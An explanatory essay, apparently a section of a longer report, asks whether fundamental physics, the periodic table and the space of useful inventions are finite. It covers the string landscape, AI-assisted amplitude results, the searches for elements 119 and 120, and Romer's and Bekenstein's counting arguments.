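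Quantum gravity is the gap with the least data. General relativity and quantum mechanics work well together where gravity is weak, but nobody has a confirmed theory of the centre of a black hole or the first moments of the universe. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at around 10^28 electronvolts, roughly a thousand trillion times the energy of the collisions that produced the Higgs boson. In 1981 Hawking suggested that a theory uniting all of physics might arrive by 1999 (Horgan, 2025, *The End of Physics?*), but physicists still do not have one.

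### Dijkgraaf and Woit on whether physics is finished

Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gave three reasons for thinking that physics had far to go in Quanta Magazine's *Contemplating the End of Physics* (2020). First, physicists had recently found the Higgs boson, detected gravitational waves and photographed the surroundings of a black hole, although he conceded that all three achievements came from much older ideas. Second, they did not understand 95 per cent of the universe. Third, people who measure progress by new particles and forces ignore most of physics, because laws also emerge from the collective behaviour of matter. He imagined physicists designing a new law first and then building a material that obeys it.

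The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, a prominent critic of string theory, replied the same day in a blog post also titled *Contemplating the End of Physics*. He thought Dijkgraaf had implicitly agreed with Horgan that the search for fundamental laws had stalled and that theorists were moving on to something else. He also objected to the figure of 95 per cent, because something's share of the universe does not show how much physicists have left to learn about it. As far as Woit could tell in 2020, dark energy amounted to a single unexplained number. Dark matter might be black holes left over from the early universe, which would not necessarily require a new particle.

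Woit is right that emergent laws cannot show that the list of fundamental laws is incomplete. But Dijkgraaf was defending physics as a whole and, as the mathematician John Baez pointed out in the comments, had never claimed that fundamental physics was over. The philosopher Tim Maudlin suggested, without meaning it as an insult, that building systems to behave in a chosen way under known laws is really engineering. An anonymous commenter made a point more useful to the search for laws: physicists could have discovered quantum mechanics from experiments on solids alone, because quantum effects appear at low temperatures as well as at short distances. If a deeper theory has similar effects, physicists may find it without a bigger accelerator.

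Woit's remark about dark energy looks less secure than it did in 2020. If the density of dark energy changes, a single number cannot describe it.

### The landscape of string theory

String theory, the best-known proposal for a final theory, would make many of the observed laws partly accidental. String theorists usually assume six extra dimensions of space, curled up too small to see. The shape of these dimensions and the fields that run through them would determine which particles and forces people observe. Physicists call each stable or long-lasting arrangement a vacuum, and the whole collection the landscape. A shape with 500 independent places for a field, each with ten possible field strengths, would allow 10^500 arrangements. *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* gives the same number of solutions for string theory.

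In *Four Big Questions with Pretty Good Answers* (2002), Wilczek had argued more generally that the observed laws might not be unique, though he warned that this was the most speculative part of his talk. But a large landscape would not mean a long list of fundamental laws. If string theory is correct, there could be 10^500 versions of particle physics, but the laws observed in any one vacuum would still follow from that single fundamental theory, just as the properties of ice and steam follow from the laws governing water molecules.

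Whether the number of vacua is finite depends on which ones count. Theorists know of infinite families of solutions in which some field strength can be any whole number, but these have a negative cosmological constant, unlike the observed universe. In 2006 Bobby Acharya and Michael Douglas conjectured that only finitely many vacua remain once theorists set limits on the size of the extra dimensions and on the energy of empty space. Benjamin Bakker, Thomas Grimm, Christian Schnell and Jacob Tsimerman proved an important part of this conjecture in 2021, showing that a given family of shapes allows only finitely many vacua of one widely studied type. Nobody has proved that the number of suitable families of shapes is finite.

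All of this evidence is mathematical, since no experiment has confirmed string theory. Theorists also disagree about whether it allows any long-lasting vacuum with a positive cosmological constant. In 2018 a group that included Cumrun Vafa conjectured that it does not, in which case dark energy would have to change over time. The DESI results are therefore relevant to the landscape too, although many other theories also allow dark energy to change.

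### Brown's proposal to change the observed laws

If other vacua exist, a civilisation might be able to move to one. In Patel's interview *Adam Brown*, the Stanford physicist Adam Brown suggests that this could give it access to more usable energy. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, even a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could never reach galaxies more than about a dozen billion light years away. If dark energy stays constant, people will only ever have access to a finite amount of usable energy. Brown suggests that distant descendants might try to lower the cosmological constant towards zero, which could remove that limit.

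He compares the change to seeding a cloud. Water vapour may stay as vapour even when it would have less energy as liquid, because a barrier lies between the two states. In the same way, engineers would use something like a very precise particle accelerator to create a small bubble of the new vacuum. The energy of a bubble of radius r is roughly:

E = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε

The first term is the energy needed to make the bubble's wall, where σ is the surface tension. The second is the energy released inside, where ε is the difference in energy density between the two vacua. A bubble with a radius smaller than 2σ/ε collapses, and a larger one expands at close to the speed of light.

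This formula, which ignores gravity, suggests a serious difficulty with removing only dark energy. ε could then be at most the present density of dark energy, about half a billionth of a joule per cubic metre. A bubble one kilometre in radius would grow only if its wall had less than about 1/270,000 of the surface tension of water. A wall made by a field with the energy scale of the Higgs would have a tension more than 10^30 times too great. The plan therefore requires a wall with extraordinarily low tension, or some other way of making the transition.

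Brown acknowledges the dangers. Concentrating that much energy could create a black hole. Most vacua would probably be lethal, and even a slight change in the strength of electromagnetism might destroy the chemistry of living things. A vacuum with a negative cosmological constant would eventually collapse. Nobody could test the process safely, because a successful bubble would engulf the laboratory and then everything else within reach.

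Brown says that the existence of different minima is well-established physics but that controlled movement between them is speculative. The plan requires a reachable vacuum with less dark energy and almost identical chemistry, and nobody has evidence of one. He also stresses that the underlying laws would stay the same. The proposal would not add to the list of fundamental laws, but if it worked, some of today's limits would apply only to the present vacuum. Brown expects the cosmological constant to matter only in tens of billions of years, so there is little urgency.

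### Whether new laws still lead to technology

Quantum mechanics is the clearest case of a fundamental theory that transformed technology. Within about 35 years of its creation, researchers had used it to develop the transistor and the laser. It was useful so soon because it governs electrons in ordinary solids, which are cheap and easy to manipulate.

General relativity has had a much smaller practical effect. Its most familiar use is in satellite navigation. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, mainly because gravity is weaker at their altitude. Without a correction, errors would grow by about 11 kilometres a day. But engineers could have measured the drift and corrected for it without knowing the theory, so it was helpful in building the system but not essential.

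The Higgs boson has had no practical use since its discovery in 2012. It survives for about 10^-22 seconds, in which light travels less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. The field associated with it gives electrons their mass, so atoms could not exist without that field, but nobody knows how to alter it in a useful way. Work on colliders has produced valuable technology, including the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN in 1989. But the Web grew out of how physicists worked and did not depend on any new law.

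According to Carroll, the pion, a short-lived particle discovered in 1947, was arguably the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a technological use. Doctors treated hundreds of cancer patients with pion beams between the 1970s and the 1990s, but the method never replaced ordinary radiotherapy. Carroll expects particles discovered in the future to be no more useful, because they will either require multibillion-dollar accelerators and decay at once, or interact too weakly for anyone to control.

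The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, shows what an exception might look like. A muon can pull two hydrogen nuclei so close together that they fuse without the extreme temperatures of a normal fusion reactor. But it lasts only about two microseconds and typically triggers around 150 fusions, which release less energy than it takes to produce the muon. A similar particle that lasted much longer could be the basis of a new energy source. Physicists have searched for new long-lived charged particles and found none, though they cannot rule out very heavy ones.

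### What AI has contributed to theoretical physics

In February 2026 an AI system found a formula that physicists had missed. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Each gluon spins in one of two senses, which physicists label plus and minus. Physicists calculate the chances of different collisions from numbers called amplitudes. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that the simplest contribution to the amplitude can be nonzero when only one of the gluons is minus. Physicists had generally presumed that it was zero.

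The usual proof depends on dividing by a quantity that compares the momenta of two gluons, and it fails if that quantity is zero. The exception arises when the quantity is zero for every pair. This can happen without making the problem trivial in Klein space, a mathematical version of spacetime with two dimensions of time, or if the momenta are complex numbers. For four gluons, the essential part of the answer is:

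½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄)

Each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of two of the gluons, so the answer can only be 1, 0 or −1. The expressions soon become unwieldy, and the one for six gluons has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, conjectured a simple formula for any number of gluons in one special region, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. The physicists then checked the solution by hand.

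This was a real discovery, and *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* quotes the physicist Nathaniel Craig calling it "journal-level research". But it revealed no new law. The formula follows from Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954 and is part of the Standard Model. It applies to conditions that no experiment can create, and Guevara and colleagues write that its role in the theory is still unclear. In March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) later rederived the usual zero for general momenta and described the new results as a special case.

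Other AI work has been closer to experiment. Mario Krenn's team at the Max Planck Society used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors that should outperform human designs, according to *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*. Better detectors could help physicists find a new law, but the designs rely on known laws.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that particle physicists are "limited by data from particle accelerators" and might not do drastically better even if they were superintelligent. He is probably right where the missing data require much higher energies. But existing data may contain clues to a new law. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than 50 years before Einstein explained it, and an AI system might similarly find one theory that explains the puzzles about dark energy and neutrinos. Rewriting old laws can also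 help physicists find new ones. In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton reformulated Newton's mechanics without changing its predictions, and physicists later used his version to build quantum mechanics.

### What would settle the question

New measurements could show that the known list is incomplete. DESI has now recorded 47 million galaxies and quasars, more than three times as many as in its 2025 analysis. If the evidence for changing dark energy passes 5 sigma and holds up under independent checks of the exploding stars, physicists will need something beyond a cosmological constant. The LUX-ZEPLIN team has more data to examine, and a few more events like the first would make a background explanation much less plausible. Physicists at JUNO, a neutrino detector in China, aim to find out which neutrinos are heaviest. If the less favoured ordering is correct, their result would raise the laboratory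 minimum for the total mass.

If those searches find nothing, the list might be complete, or the next law might lie beyond the reach of experiments. As Bohm argued, no test can show that a law holds under conditions nobody has tried. The best evidence of completeness would be a theory that covered quantum gravity, predicted the 30 or so unexplained numbers without adjustment, and then passed new tests.

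Physicists might never get that evidence if the landscape is real, because some of the numbers would then be accidents of the local vacuum. They would have to look for other signs, such as marks that a collision with another bubble universe could have left in the cosmic microwave background. Astronomers have searched for these marks and found none that are convincing.

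## Does the periodic table end?

The argument from a finite nature also assumes a finite number of elements, which is probably right, although nobody knows how many there are. The periodic table will probably end because heavier nuclei are too short-lived, before electrons set any limit. Popular accounts often put the end at element 137, where a simple formula for the energy of an electron breaks down, but a real nucleus with 137 protons could still hold electrons.

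### The limit on atoms

In 1928 Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that combines quantum mechanics with special relativity. For a single electron in the lowest energy level around a nucleus with Z protons, it gives:

E = mc²√(1 − (Zα)²)

Here E is the electron's total energy, and mc² is its energy at rest, 511,000 electronvolts. The fine-structure constant, α, measures the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137. The difference between mc² and E is the energy needed to pull the electron away from the nucleus. It is 13.6 electronvolts for hydrogen and about 132,000 for uranium.

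If Zα is greater than 1, the number under the square root is negative and the formula gives no real energy. Since 1/α is 137.036, the formula works for element 137 and fails for element 138. Niels Bohr's older model of the atom gives the same limit. In his model, the innermost electron circles the nucleus at Zα times the speed of light, so it would have to travel faster than light in any element beyond 137.

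People sometimes call element 137 "feynmanium", but the evidence that Feynman proposed this limit is thin. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Will We Reach the End of the Periodic Table?* reports only that he "is said to have" done so. *An Elementary end of the Periodic Table* (He and Garoufalidis, 2018) credits him without citing anything he wrote. *A Note on the Prehistory of Superheavy Elements* (Kragh, 2012) traces the limit to a remark that Bohr published in 1923, when Feynman was five. Arnold Sommerfeld derived it more fully in 1924, from an earlier theory that gives the same energy for the lowest level.

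The formula fails at 138 because it treats the nucleus as a point, whose pull grows without limit as an electron approaches. A real nucleus is a ball several million-billionths of a metre across, and the pull weakens inside it. When physicists put a nucleus of realistic size into Dirac's equation, the lowest level still exists at element 138, and its energy keeps falling smoothly as they add protons.

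The next critical point comes at about element 172 or 173, depending on the calculation. There E reaches −mc², so the electron is bound by 2mc², or about 1.02 million electronvolts. That is the energy needed to create an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, out of empty space. If the lowest level has a vacancy, an electron can therefore appear in it while a positron flies away.

This need not end the periodic table. The lowest level holds only two electrons, so a bare nucleus would emit at most two positrons as that level fills. In an ordinary atom the level is already full, so no positrons are emitted. In both cases the nucleus keeps all its protons and remains the same element.

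Physicists have tried to observe the effect by colliding uranium nuclei, which together have 184 protons. In the 1980s, teams at GSI, a heavy-ion laboratory in Darmstadt, Germany, found unexpected peaks in the energies of the emitted positrons, but more sensitive experiments later failed to reproduce them. The nuclei stay close together for only about 10^-21 seconds, which leaves very little time for a positron to emerge.

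### The nucleus as a charged drop

The strong force holds the protons and neutrons in a nucleus together, but it acts only between near neighbours, whereas electrical repulsion acts between every pair of protons. A large nucleus therefore behaves much like an electrically charged drop of liquid. Particles at the surface have fewer neighbours, which creates a surface tension that keeps the drop round, while the repulsion tends to push it apart.

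If a nucleus has A protons and neutrons in total, its two energies, in millions of electronvolts, are roughly:

Surface energy = 17.8 × A^(2/3)

Electrical energy = 0.71 × Z²/A^(1/3)

When a round drop stretches slightly, its surface energy rises and its electrical energy falls. The percentage rise is twice the percentage fall. The drop therefore has nothing to stop it from stretching further if its electrical energy is more than twice its surface energy. Putting in the two formulas gives the condition for instant fission:

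Z²/A > 2 × 17.8/0.71 ≈ 50

For uranium-238, Z²/A is 92²/238, or about 36. For oganesson-294, the heaviest nucleus anyone has made, it is about 47. Extra neutrons lower the ratio, but a nucleus can hold only so many before some decay into protons. In very heavy nuclei, A is about 2.5 times Z, so the ratio would reach 50 at around element 125.

A drop can also split below that threshold. It first has to stretch past an energy barrier, but quantum mechanics lets it tunnel through if the barrier is low enough. The barrier is about 6 million electronvolts for uranium-238, which hardly ever splits on its own. For oganesson, the drop formulas give a barrier well under 1 million electronvolts, so it should split almost at once. After the discovery of fission, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the drop picture to put the end of the table at about element 100, as He and Garoufalidis note.

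Physicists have since made 18 elements beyond that. Oganesson-294 has a half-life of about 0.7 milliseconds and usually decays by emitting an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) instead of splitting, so something other than surface tension must be holding it together.

### Shells and the island of stability

Protons and neutrons occupy energy levels grouped into shells, much as electrons do in atoms. A nucleus is especially tightly bound when a shell is full. Physicists call the numbers that fill shells "magic". Lead-208, with 82 protons and 126 neutrons, is the heaviest known nucleus with magic numbers of both. Full or nearly full shells also raise the barrier against fission, because stretching the nucleus disturbs them.

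In the 1960s theorists calculated that the next magic numbers might be 114 protons and 184 neutrons. Some early estimates gave nuclei near this combination lifetimes comparable to the age of the Earth. Physicists pictured an "island of stability" separated from uranium and its neighbours by a sea of nuclei that decay quickly.

Experiments support part of this picture. The lifetime of copernicium, element 112, increases from less than a thousandth of a second to about 30 seconds as its isotopes get closer to 184 neutrons. But nobody has reached 184. Hagino (2018), in *Superheavy Elements*, notes that flerovium-289, the heaviest known isotope of element 114, has 175 neutrons, nine too few. The location of the island's centre is also unclear. A more modern calculation that Hagino cites gives two further candidates, one with 120 protons and 172 neutrons and the other with 126 protons and 184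 neutrons.

GSI's *Greetings from the island of enhanced stability* (2024) summarises a review of the subject by Smits, Düllmann, Indelicato, Nazarewicz and Schwerdtfeger in *Nature Reviews Physics* (2024). Physicists have reached the edge of this island, a region where superheavy nuclei last longer. This confirms that nuclear shells extend the lifetimes of these nuclei, but physicists do not know how large the island is. Theorists disagree about where the longest lifetimes will occur and how long they will be, but they generally agree that no superheavy nucleus will be truly stable.

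Collisions between neutron stars produce many heavy elements and might produce superheavy ones. If any of these had a half-life of hundreds of millions of years, traces could have survived on Earth or in meteorites. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the chemist Edward Anders suggested in the late 1960s that xenon in a Mexican meteorite had come from such an element, but he later withdrew the idea. Nobody has confirmed any trace, although superheavy elements that rarely formed or that decayed sooner could have escaped notice.

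### How long a nucleus must last

By convention, a nucleus has to last about 10^-14 seconds to count as an element, roughly the time it takes to gather its outer electrons and become an atom. Two colliding nuclei often stick together for much less time than this before separating, so physicists do not count the combined object as a new element.

The rule makes the number of elements partly a matter of definition. Smithsonian Magazine, for instance, gives a threshold a thousand times longer. That difference moves the end of the table by only four or five elements, because on the recent trend each extra proton cuts the longest known half-life to about a fifth.

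Chemists need far longer than 10^-14 seconds to study an element. Flerovium is the heaviest element for which they have chemical data, and its longest-lived known isotope has a half-life of about two seconds.

### Estimates of the last element

Published estimates of the last element range from below 100 to above 2,000, mainly because they rest on different assumptions:

| Assumption | Last element |
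|---|---|
| A nucleus is a charged drop without shells (Meitner and Frisch) | About 100 |
| Half-lives keep falling at the same rate, and a nucleus must last 10^-14 seconds | 129 |
| The nucleus is a point | 137 |
| Half-lives keep falling at the same rate, and a nucleus must last for the Planck time | 168 |
| The lowest electron level must stay above −mc² | 172 or 173 |
| The innermost electron must orbit outside the nucleus, ignoring relativity | 2,310 |

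The figures of 129 and 168 come from He and Garoufalidis. They took the longest-lived known isotope of each element from uranium to oganesson and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its half-life, τ, in seconds:

ln τ = 195.68 − 1.76Z

They then found that the line reaches the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, at 168, which they describe as an absolute theoretical bound. Physicists expect present ideas of space and time to fail at the Planck time.

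This estimate uses half-lives for elements 115 to 118 that are about a thousand times too short, perhaps because of a mistake in converting units. With the correct values, the same method puts the last element at 176 using the Planck time and 133 using the 10^-14 second rule. The Planck time also has little to do with nuclei. Light travels only about 10^-20 of the width of a proton in that time, so no nucleus could break apart so quickly. The 10^-14 second rule is much more relevant, though He and Garoufalidis considered their own extrapolation to it too naive.

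A straight line also leaves out the effects of nuclear shells, which could make half-lives rise again or fall faster. The line depends on which isotopes laboratories have made. Collisions tend to produce superheavy nuclei with too few neutrons, so the longest-lived isotope of an element may be one that nobody has observed.

The largest estimate in the table, more than 2,000, comes from *Superheavy elements* (Kostyghin, Vaschenko and Loza, 2012) and is not credible. It assumes that nuclei can grow indefinitely without splitting. The paper also claims that laboratories have already found long-lived superheavy elements, which other physicists have not confirmed. The estimate still shows how much one assumption can matter. In 1923, the Norwegian physicist Svein Rosseland used almost the same rule, arguing that the innermost electron must not hit the nucleus. He did not calculate a limit, but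 his formula, which includes relativity, gives about 134.

Earlier estimates tended to end at the heaviest element then known. According to Kragh, one version of Sommerfeld's theory gave a limit of 68, but Sommerfeld suggested that the effect of other electrons might raise it to 92, the atomic number of uranium. In 1932 Vishnu Narlikar modified a calculation that had given 137 and got 92. Two years later Walter Glaser and Kurt Sitte calculated 90.5 and argued that a correction might raise this to 92. Physicists made elements 93 and 94 in 1940 and 1941.

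In 1928 Walter Gordon found that a mathematical condition for solving Dirac's equation required Z to be below 118.7. The table now stops at 118, but this match is an equally misleading coincidence, because Gordon's condition applied to a point nucleus.

The limit on nuclei is the most likely to matter. If half-lives keep falling at their recent rate, the last element would be around number 130, though a strong shell effect could move it in either direction. No current theory is accurate enough to give a better estimate. Witold Nazarewicz, a physicist who co-wrote the 2024 review, told Smithsonian Magazine that "we really do not know what is the heaviest element that could exist".

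### Why new elements are so hard to make

Physicists discovered 22 elements between 1935 and 2010, or about one every three years, and have discovered none since. They made the heaviest ones by firing calcium-48 at heavier elements. Calcium-48 has 20 protons and 28 neutrons, both magic numbers, which makes the combined nucleus more likely to survive. *Toward the Discovery of New Elements* (Gates, 2026) reports that this method produced elements 114 to 118 at rates of an atom a day or more.

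Making element 119 with a calcium beam requires a target of einsteinium, and making element 120 requires one of fermium. Myhre, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication of californium-249 targets to enable the search for element 120*, explain that a target needs tens of milligrams, but reactors produce einsteinium in micrograms and fermium in picograms. Laboratories therefore have to use heavier beams, such as titanium, vanadium or chromium, on targets they can obtain.

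Fusion has three stages. The two nuclei first have to get close enough to touch, despite their electrical repulsion. They then have to merge into one nucleus, but most pairs separate again. Finally, the hot merged nucleus has to cool by emitting a few neutrons before it splits. In measurements Hagino gives for copernicium, only about one in a hundred billion pairs that touched produced a surviving atom.

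Physicists express the chance of success as a cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents for a given reaction. For superheavy elements they measure it in femtobarns, each equal to 10^-43 square metres. In the Japanese experiment that discovered nihonium, element 113, a cross section of 22 femtobarns meant about one atom every 200 days, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

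*Towards the Discovery of New Elements* (2024) describes experiments at Berkeley in which the beam strikes a rotating wheel carrying the target material. Any new nuclei pass through a chamber of thin helium gas, where magnets separate them from the beam, and land in a detector. Physicists identify an atom from the sequence of alpha particles it emits as it decays, preferably into known isotopes.

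### The searches for elements 119 and 120

As of late 2026, no laboratory has announced either element. In October the Swedish physicist Rudolph (2026), in *Vad finns bortom det periodiska systemets gränser?*, confirmed that nobody had yet made element 120. The main searches stand as follows:

| Laboratory | Reaction | Element | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSI, Germany | Titanium-50 on berkelium-249 | 119 | Found nothing |
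| GSI, Germany | Titanium-50 on californium-249 | 120 | Found nothing |
| RIKEN, Japan | Vanadium-51 on curium-248 | 119 | Reached its planned sensitivity and paused |
| Berkeley, United States | Titanium-50 on californium-249 | 120 | Awaiting its target in September 2026 |
| Lanzhou, China | Chromium-54 on americium-243 | 119 | Announced no new element |
| Dubna, Russia | Titanium and chromium beams | 119 and 120 | Completed test reactions |

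RIKEN has made the longest recent attempt to make element 119. According to *Beyond oganesson* (Hunt, 2026), the search began in October 2020 with an upgraded accelerator whose beam is five times as intense as the one that produced nihonium. Morimoto reported in May 2026, in *Search for element 119 in the 248Cm(51V,xn) reaction at RIKEN*, that the team had temporarily ended the search and was planning its next strategy. The team announced no detection.

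Berkeley first tested its titanium beam on plutonium, to make livermorium, element 116. It found two atoms in 22 days, and Science News Explores' *The periodic table might soon have a new element* reports that the team expected element 120 to take about ten times as long. The laboratory had hoped to begin the search for element 120 in 2025, but in September 2026 Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee was still making the target, which needs about 45 milligrams of californium. ANS's *Berkeley Lab’s titanium beam targets one goal* reports that seeing a few atoms of element 120 could take several years. Oak Ridge also supplied the curium for RIKEN's search, so two of the main attempts have depended on the same supplier.

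Dubna has also made livermorium with titanium, and found that titanium reactions are about ten times as productive as chromium ones, which puts Lanzhou's chromium beam at a disadvantage. Lanzhou was still preparing its search in March 2026, according to *Microscopic quasifission dynamics of the 54Cr+243Am reaction* (2026). In May, Gan's summary in *Recent results of SHANS2* (2026) mentioned the reaction and some new isotopes but no new element.

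Politics has slowed the work too. Dubna and American laboratories discovered several superheavy elements together, but the US State Department refused to renew their agreement in 2017. Sanctions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made it harder for Russian scientists to import equipment. Hunt reports that Dubna spent $60 million on a new facility and had planned to start looking for element 119 in 2019.

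Nobody can predict reliably how long success will take. Pore (2025) noted in *Progress Toward the Discovery of the New Element E120* that predicted cross sections for element 120 differed by more than a factor of a thousand. In *Formation of superheavy elements 119 and 120*, Kayumov (2026) calculated cross sections of 18 femtobarns for Berkeley's reaction and 27 for titanium on berkelium. Other reasonable assumptions about nuclear masses and fission barriers reduce these figures by a factor of up to 25.

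The measured cross sections for making livermorium with titanium are between 220 and 440 femtobarns. If Berkeley's production rate scales in proportion to the cross section, a cross section of 18 femtobarns would yield one atom of element 120 every four to nine months. A cross section 25 times smaller would yield one atom every nine to 18 years.

GSI's failure to make elements 119 and 120 reveals little about whether they can exist. Its searches could have detected cross sections as small as about 65 femtobarns for element 119 and 200 for element 120. Kayumov calculates cross sections of only 6 and 4 femtobarns at the energies GSI used, so the searches would be expected to find nothing.

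### What more elements would add to technology

Elements 119 and 120 would easily count as elements but would be useless as materials. Kayumov predicts half-lives of 16 to 230 microseconds for isotopes of element 119 and 1 to 12 microseconds for those of element 120. Even with a half-life of 12 microseconds, a laboratory would have to make about 58,000 atoms of element 120 a second to keep an average of one in existence.

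A longer half-life would not solve the problem by itself. If an element had a half-life of one year and a laboratory made one atom a day, the stock would never exceed about 530 atoms. Many smoke detectors use americium, element 95. Each contains only about 0.3 micrograms, but that is about 700 trillion atoms, which would take two trillion years to make at one a day.

The heavy artificial elements that people use come from reactors. A nucleus absorbs neutrons one after another, and some of these turn into protons, which raises the atomic number. This is how reactors make the plutonium that powers some spacecraft and the californium used as a compact neutron source. The process stops at fermium, element 100, because fermium-258 splits in less than a thousandth of a second, before it can absorb another neutron. Every heavier element has so far required accelerators that make atoms one at a time,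 and none has a use outside research.

An island with long-lived nuclei could change this only if someone also found a way to make them in bulk. Hagino considers two ways to reach the island: beams of radioactive nuclei with extra neutrons, and collisions in which one nucleus passes several neutrons to another. The available beams are weak, and neither method is close to producing visible quantities. The most obvious use for such a material would be as a source of energy or neutrons, where it would have to compete with uranium, plutonium and californium.

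Superheavy elements can be useful indirectly, because they test the theories chemists apply to ordinary heavy elements. In a large atom, the inner electrons move so fast that relativity changes the atom's chemistry. This effect gives gold its colour, and calculations suggest that it provides most of the voltage of a car's lead–acid battery. It is stronger in heavier elements. Nature's *超重元素の結合を弱める相対論的効果を観測* reports that researchers measured a chemical bond in a compound of seaborgium, element 106, and found that relativity weakened it. Results like this can improve calculations about gold or lead.

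The end of the periodic table makes little practical difference to technology. Engineers can already obtain about 90 elements in useful quantities, and these can form far more compounds than anyone could test. An extra element that lasts for microseconds adds almost nothing to that supply.

### What would settle the limit

Making element 120 would be a useful test, though it would not show where the table ends. Berkeley's reaction would most likely produce an isotope with 176 neutrons, eight short of 184. If half-lives continued on the corrected trend from uranium to oganesson, this isotope would have a half-life of about 7 microseconds, within the range Kayumov predicts. A much longer half-life would suggest a shell near 120 protons, and a much shorter one would suggest that the end of the table is closer. Rudolph also expects the element to help physicists locate the island of stability.

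Experimenters also need isotopes with more neutrons, because they cannot tell how large the island is from nuclei at its edge. *Pushing the limit of the periodic table with superheavy elements* (2024), from the Facility for Rare Isotope Beams (FRIB) in Michigan, describes plans there to study ways of reaching them. Meanwhile, FRIB theorists are using machine learning to improve predictions for nuclei that nobody can yet measure.

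No search can prove that an element is impossible. If an experiment finds nothing, the cross section may have been too small or the atoms may have decayed too soon. New atoms typically take about a microsecond to travel from the target to the detector, 100 million times longer than the 10^-14 seconds they must last to count as an element. Several elements might therefore exist under the official rule without showing up in any current detector.

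Physicists have other ways to study shorter lifetimes. In 2008 a team at the French laboratory GANIL reported that some collisions had produced nuclei with 120 and 124 protons that took longer than 10^-18 seconds to split. This suggests that shells helped hold them together. But the measurement did not show that they lasted anywhere near 10^-14 seconds, so the team had not discovered elements 120 and 124.

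To show that an element is the last one, physicists would need a theory that correctly predicted the half-lives of newly made isotopes and then showed that every isotope of every heavier element decays too quickly. They would also have to rule out unfamiliar forms of nuclear matter. Some theorists have suggested that a nucleus with more than about 300 protons and neutrons could turn into a stable droplet of quarks that are no longer grouped into separate protons and neutrons. Such droplets might grow much larger than any ordinary nucleus, but no experiment has found one.

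## Do finite ingredients leave a finite number of useful inventions?

Finite ingredients leave a finite number of useful inventions if inventions have a maximum size, but that number is far too large for anyone to try them all. In practice, progress depends on whether people keep finding better recipes as they test more of them.

### Counting the possibilities

The 118 known elements make 6,903 pairs, 266,916 sets of three and 7,673,835 sets of four. Laboratories could eventually work through lists of that length, but the same elements can form different materials depending on their proportions and structure. Carbon and oxygen form both carbon dioxide, which makes drinks fizzy, and carbon monoxide, which is poisonous. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, with the atoms arranged differently.

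Romer's estimate of 330 billion four-element recipes, published in Econlib, includes proportions but counts each recipe 24 times. He started with about 100 elements and multiplied 100 × 99 × 98 × 97, which counts copper, yttrium, barium and oxygen once for every order in which they can be listed. He then multiplied by about 3,500 lists of proportions, which already cover every way of assigning amounts to the four elements. Without the repeats there are about 13.5 billion recipes, and testing 1,000 a day would take 37,000 years instead of nearly a million. His conclusion still holds, because he allowed only whole-number proportions up to 10 and left out temperature, pressure and mixtures of more than four elements.

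Many of these mixtures would never form a compound. In 2016 Daniel Davies and colleagues calculated that the first 103 elements give more than 10^12 four-element formulas, of which about 10^10 satisfy basic chemical rules about how atoms share electric charge. Scientists record the inorganic crystals they have made in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which had 245,944 entries in 2026, according to *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026). Even if every entry were a different four-element compound, the database would contain only about one in 40,000 of the plausible formulas.

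Carbon-based molecules are far more numerous, because carbon atoms link into chains and rings. Estimates of the number of possible drug-like molecules range from about 10^33 to 10^60. The higher figure, which Regine Bohacek and colleagues published in 1996, covers molecules of up to 30 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Chemists have registered a few hundred million substances of all kinds. Making one molecule of each of the 10^60 kinds would take about 400,000 times the mass of the Sun. Making one of each of the 10^33 would take only about 800,000 tonnes of material, but a factory that made a billion different molecules a second would take some 30 million billion years to finish.

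### The strict limit

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on how much information an object can hold. For an object of mass m that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the limit in bits is:

I = 2πcRm / (ħ ln 2)

Here c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. One kilogram within a radius of one metre can hold at most about 2.6 × 10^43 bits.

Bekenstein's argument relied on black holes. A black hole's entropy, a measure of the information hidden inside it, is proportional to its surface area. If an object with too much information for its size and energy fell in, the surface area would grow too little to make up for the entropy lost with the object. The total entropy of the universe would then fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics.

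An object that holds I bits has at most 2^I distinguishable states, so only finitely many different one-kilogram devices can fit inside the sphere, however many elements exist. Real materials hold far fewer bits than the limit allows. A litre of water at room temperature has an entropy equivalent to about 4 × 10^26 bits.

Even very short recipes are too numerous to test. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the big bang. The number of possible 400-bit recipes, each about as long as 50 characters of plain text, is larger than that. Neither people nor AI could therefore search through all possible devices.

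### Recipes made from other recipes

Romer used counts like these in 1993 to argue that a finite stock of raw materials does not stop economic growth. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, credits him with observing that a children's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. If a child adds zero to nine whole spoonfuls from each of 100 jars, there are 10^100 possible mixtures, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

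The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked at one of Romer's early seminars whether most combinations weren't useless, "like chicken ice cream". Romer's best answer is the cow, which he describes as a mobile chemical refinery that finds its own inputs, repairs itself, builds its own replacements and turns a renewable resource into milk. Nobody could have guessed from a list of elements that a cow was possible.

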